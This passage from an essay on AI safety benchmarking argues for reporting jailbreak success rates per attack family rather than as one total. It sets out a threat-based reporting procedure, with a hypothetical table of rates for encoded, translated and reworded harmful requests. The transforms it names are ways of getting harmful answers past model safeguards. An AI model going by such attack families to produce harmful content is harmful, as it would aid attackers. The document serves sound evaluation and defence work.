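The main argument for a single number is that it helps people choose a model. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists informing purchasers among the benchmarks' uses, and few purchasers can weigh a dozen success rates against each other. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) quotes Peter Mattson, a co-chair of the MLCommons project, as wanting grades to be "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". A company can also set a limit on the number in advance and refuse to release or buy a model that exceeds it.

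Another argument for publishing an official total is that it at least gives everyone the same formula. If a benchmark has no official total, other people will make their own. A seller can also advertise the family in which its model does best, while a competitor quotes the one in which it does worst.

But a total fixes how much each score counts, and the buyer may want to weight them differently. Some products accept only English text and block anything that looks encoded, so their owners can reasonably give less weight to the Malayalam and base64 scores. This applies only if the product enforces the restriction, because an attacker can use any language the model accepts, even if all the customers speak English.

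Developers need separate scores even more, because a model that fails on Swahili prompts needs different training from one that fails on persuasive ones. Separate scores also help explain changes in the total. If it falls from 20% to 15%, the model may have improved a little against every family of attacks, or improved a lot against one and got worse against another.

For ordinary safety tests, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives non-experts an overall grade and experts a breakdown by type of harm. This compromise would also work for attack families, and it seems the best option if the overall grade describes a stated threat. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark doesn't offer it yet, because Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by attack category.

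Goel and colleagues also caution that their grade doesn't assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A buyer who wants to know whether a determined person could get a dangerous answer should look at the maximum or the union, which neither the gap nor the grade provides.

### A reporting procedure

A tester should begin by writing down the threat. Chouldechova and colleagues divide this into what counts as a success, which requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as access and resources. For example, the threat might be a person with no technical training who wants usable instructions for a cyberattack, has free translation and encoding tools, and tries each form of a request once. This rules out some comparisons, such as with a search that sends 96 prompts per request, because that search represents a different threat.

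The tester should next use harmless requests to check whether the model understands each form, and mark any it can't handle as unusable before looking at the attack results. Otherwise, the tester might be tempted to discard only inconvenient scores.

The judge then needs checking on each transform. In a preliminary check against 600 human labels, Timm and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged 2.9% of failed attacks as successful and missed 28.5% of successful ones. It missed 11% of the successes in cybersecurity and 34% in biology, and it missed all five successes on GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues published these errors by subject and by model, but not by transform, so readers can't tell whether the judge does worse on answers to encoded or translated requests.

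After those checks, the tester can report results for each family. The table gives an example for a hypothetical model, with 400 harmful requests in each form and one attempt per request. In every usable form, people labelled 100 successes and 200 failures to measure the judge's errors.

| Form | Harmless requests answered | Successes the judge detects | Failures it wrongly flags | Measured success rate | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
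|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 97% | 90% | 2% | 6% | 5% (1% to 8%) |
| Plain rewording | 96% | 90% | 2% | 9% | 8% (4% to 12%) |
| Base64 | 90% | 85% | 5% | 9% | 5% (0% to 10%) |
| Swahili | 80% | 80% | 10% | 24% | 20% (12% to 28%) |
| Invented cipher | 6% | Not tested | Not tested | 1% | Unusable |

The intervals allow for chance in both the requests and the judge's measured error rates. Base64 and plain rewording have the same measured rate, but the base64 result is less certain because the judge is less accurate on the base64 responses. Labelling more of those responses would narrow the base64 interval.

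In Swahili, the model gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests, which is the relevant figure for someone deploying it today. But it answers only 80% of harmless requests in Swahili, so it gives harmful answers to about 20 / 80, or 25%, of the harmful requests it can handle. A developer who expects the next version to read Swahili better should plan for a rate closer to 25%.

Only then should the tester consider a total, and which one depends on the threat. If the attacker knows the model's weakest form and uses only that, the total is 20%. If the attacker tries all four usable forms, the total is the union, which is between 20% and 38% given these rates. Calculating it exactly would require the outcomes for each request. A plain average would be about 9%, but it would describe the threat only if attackers chose among the four forms at random. A tester who can't say which attacker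 a total describes should publish the four rates without one.
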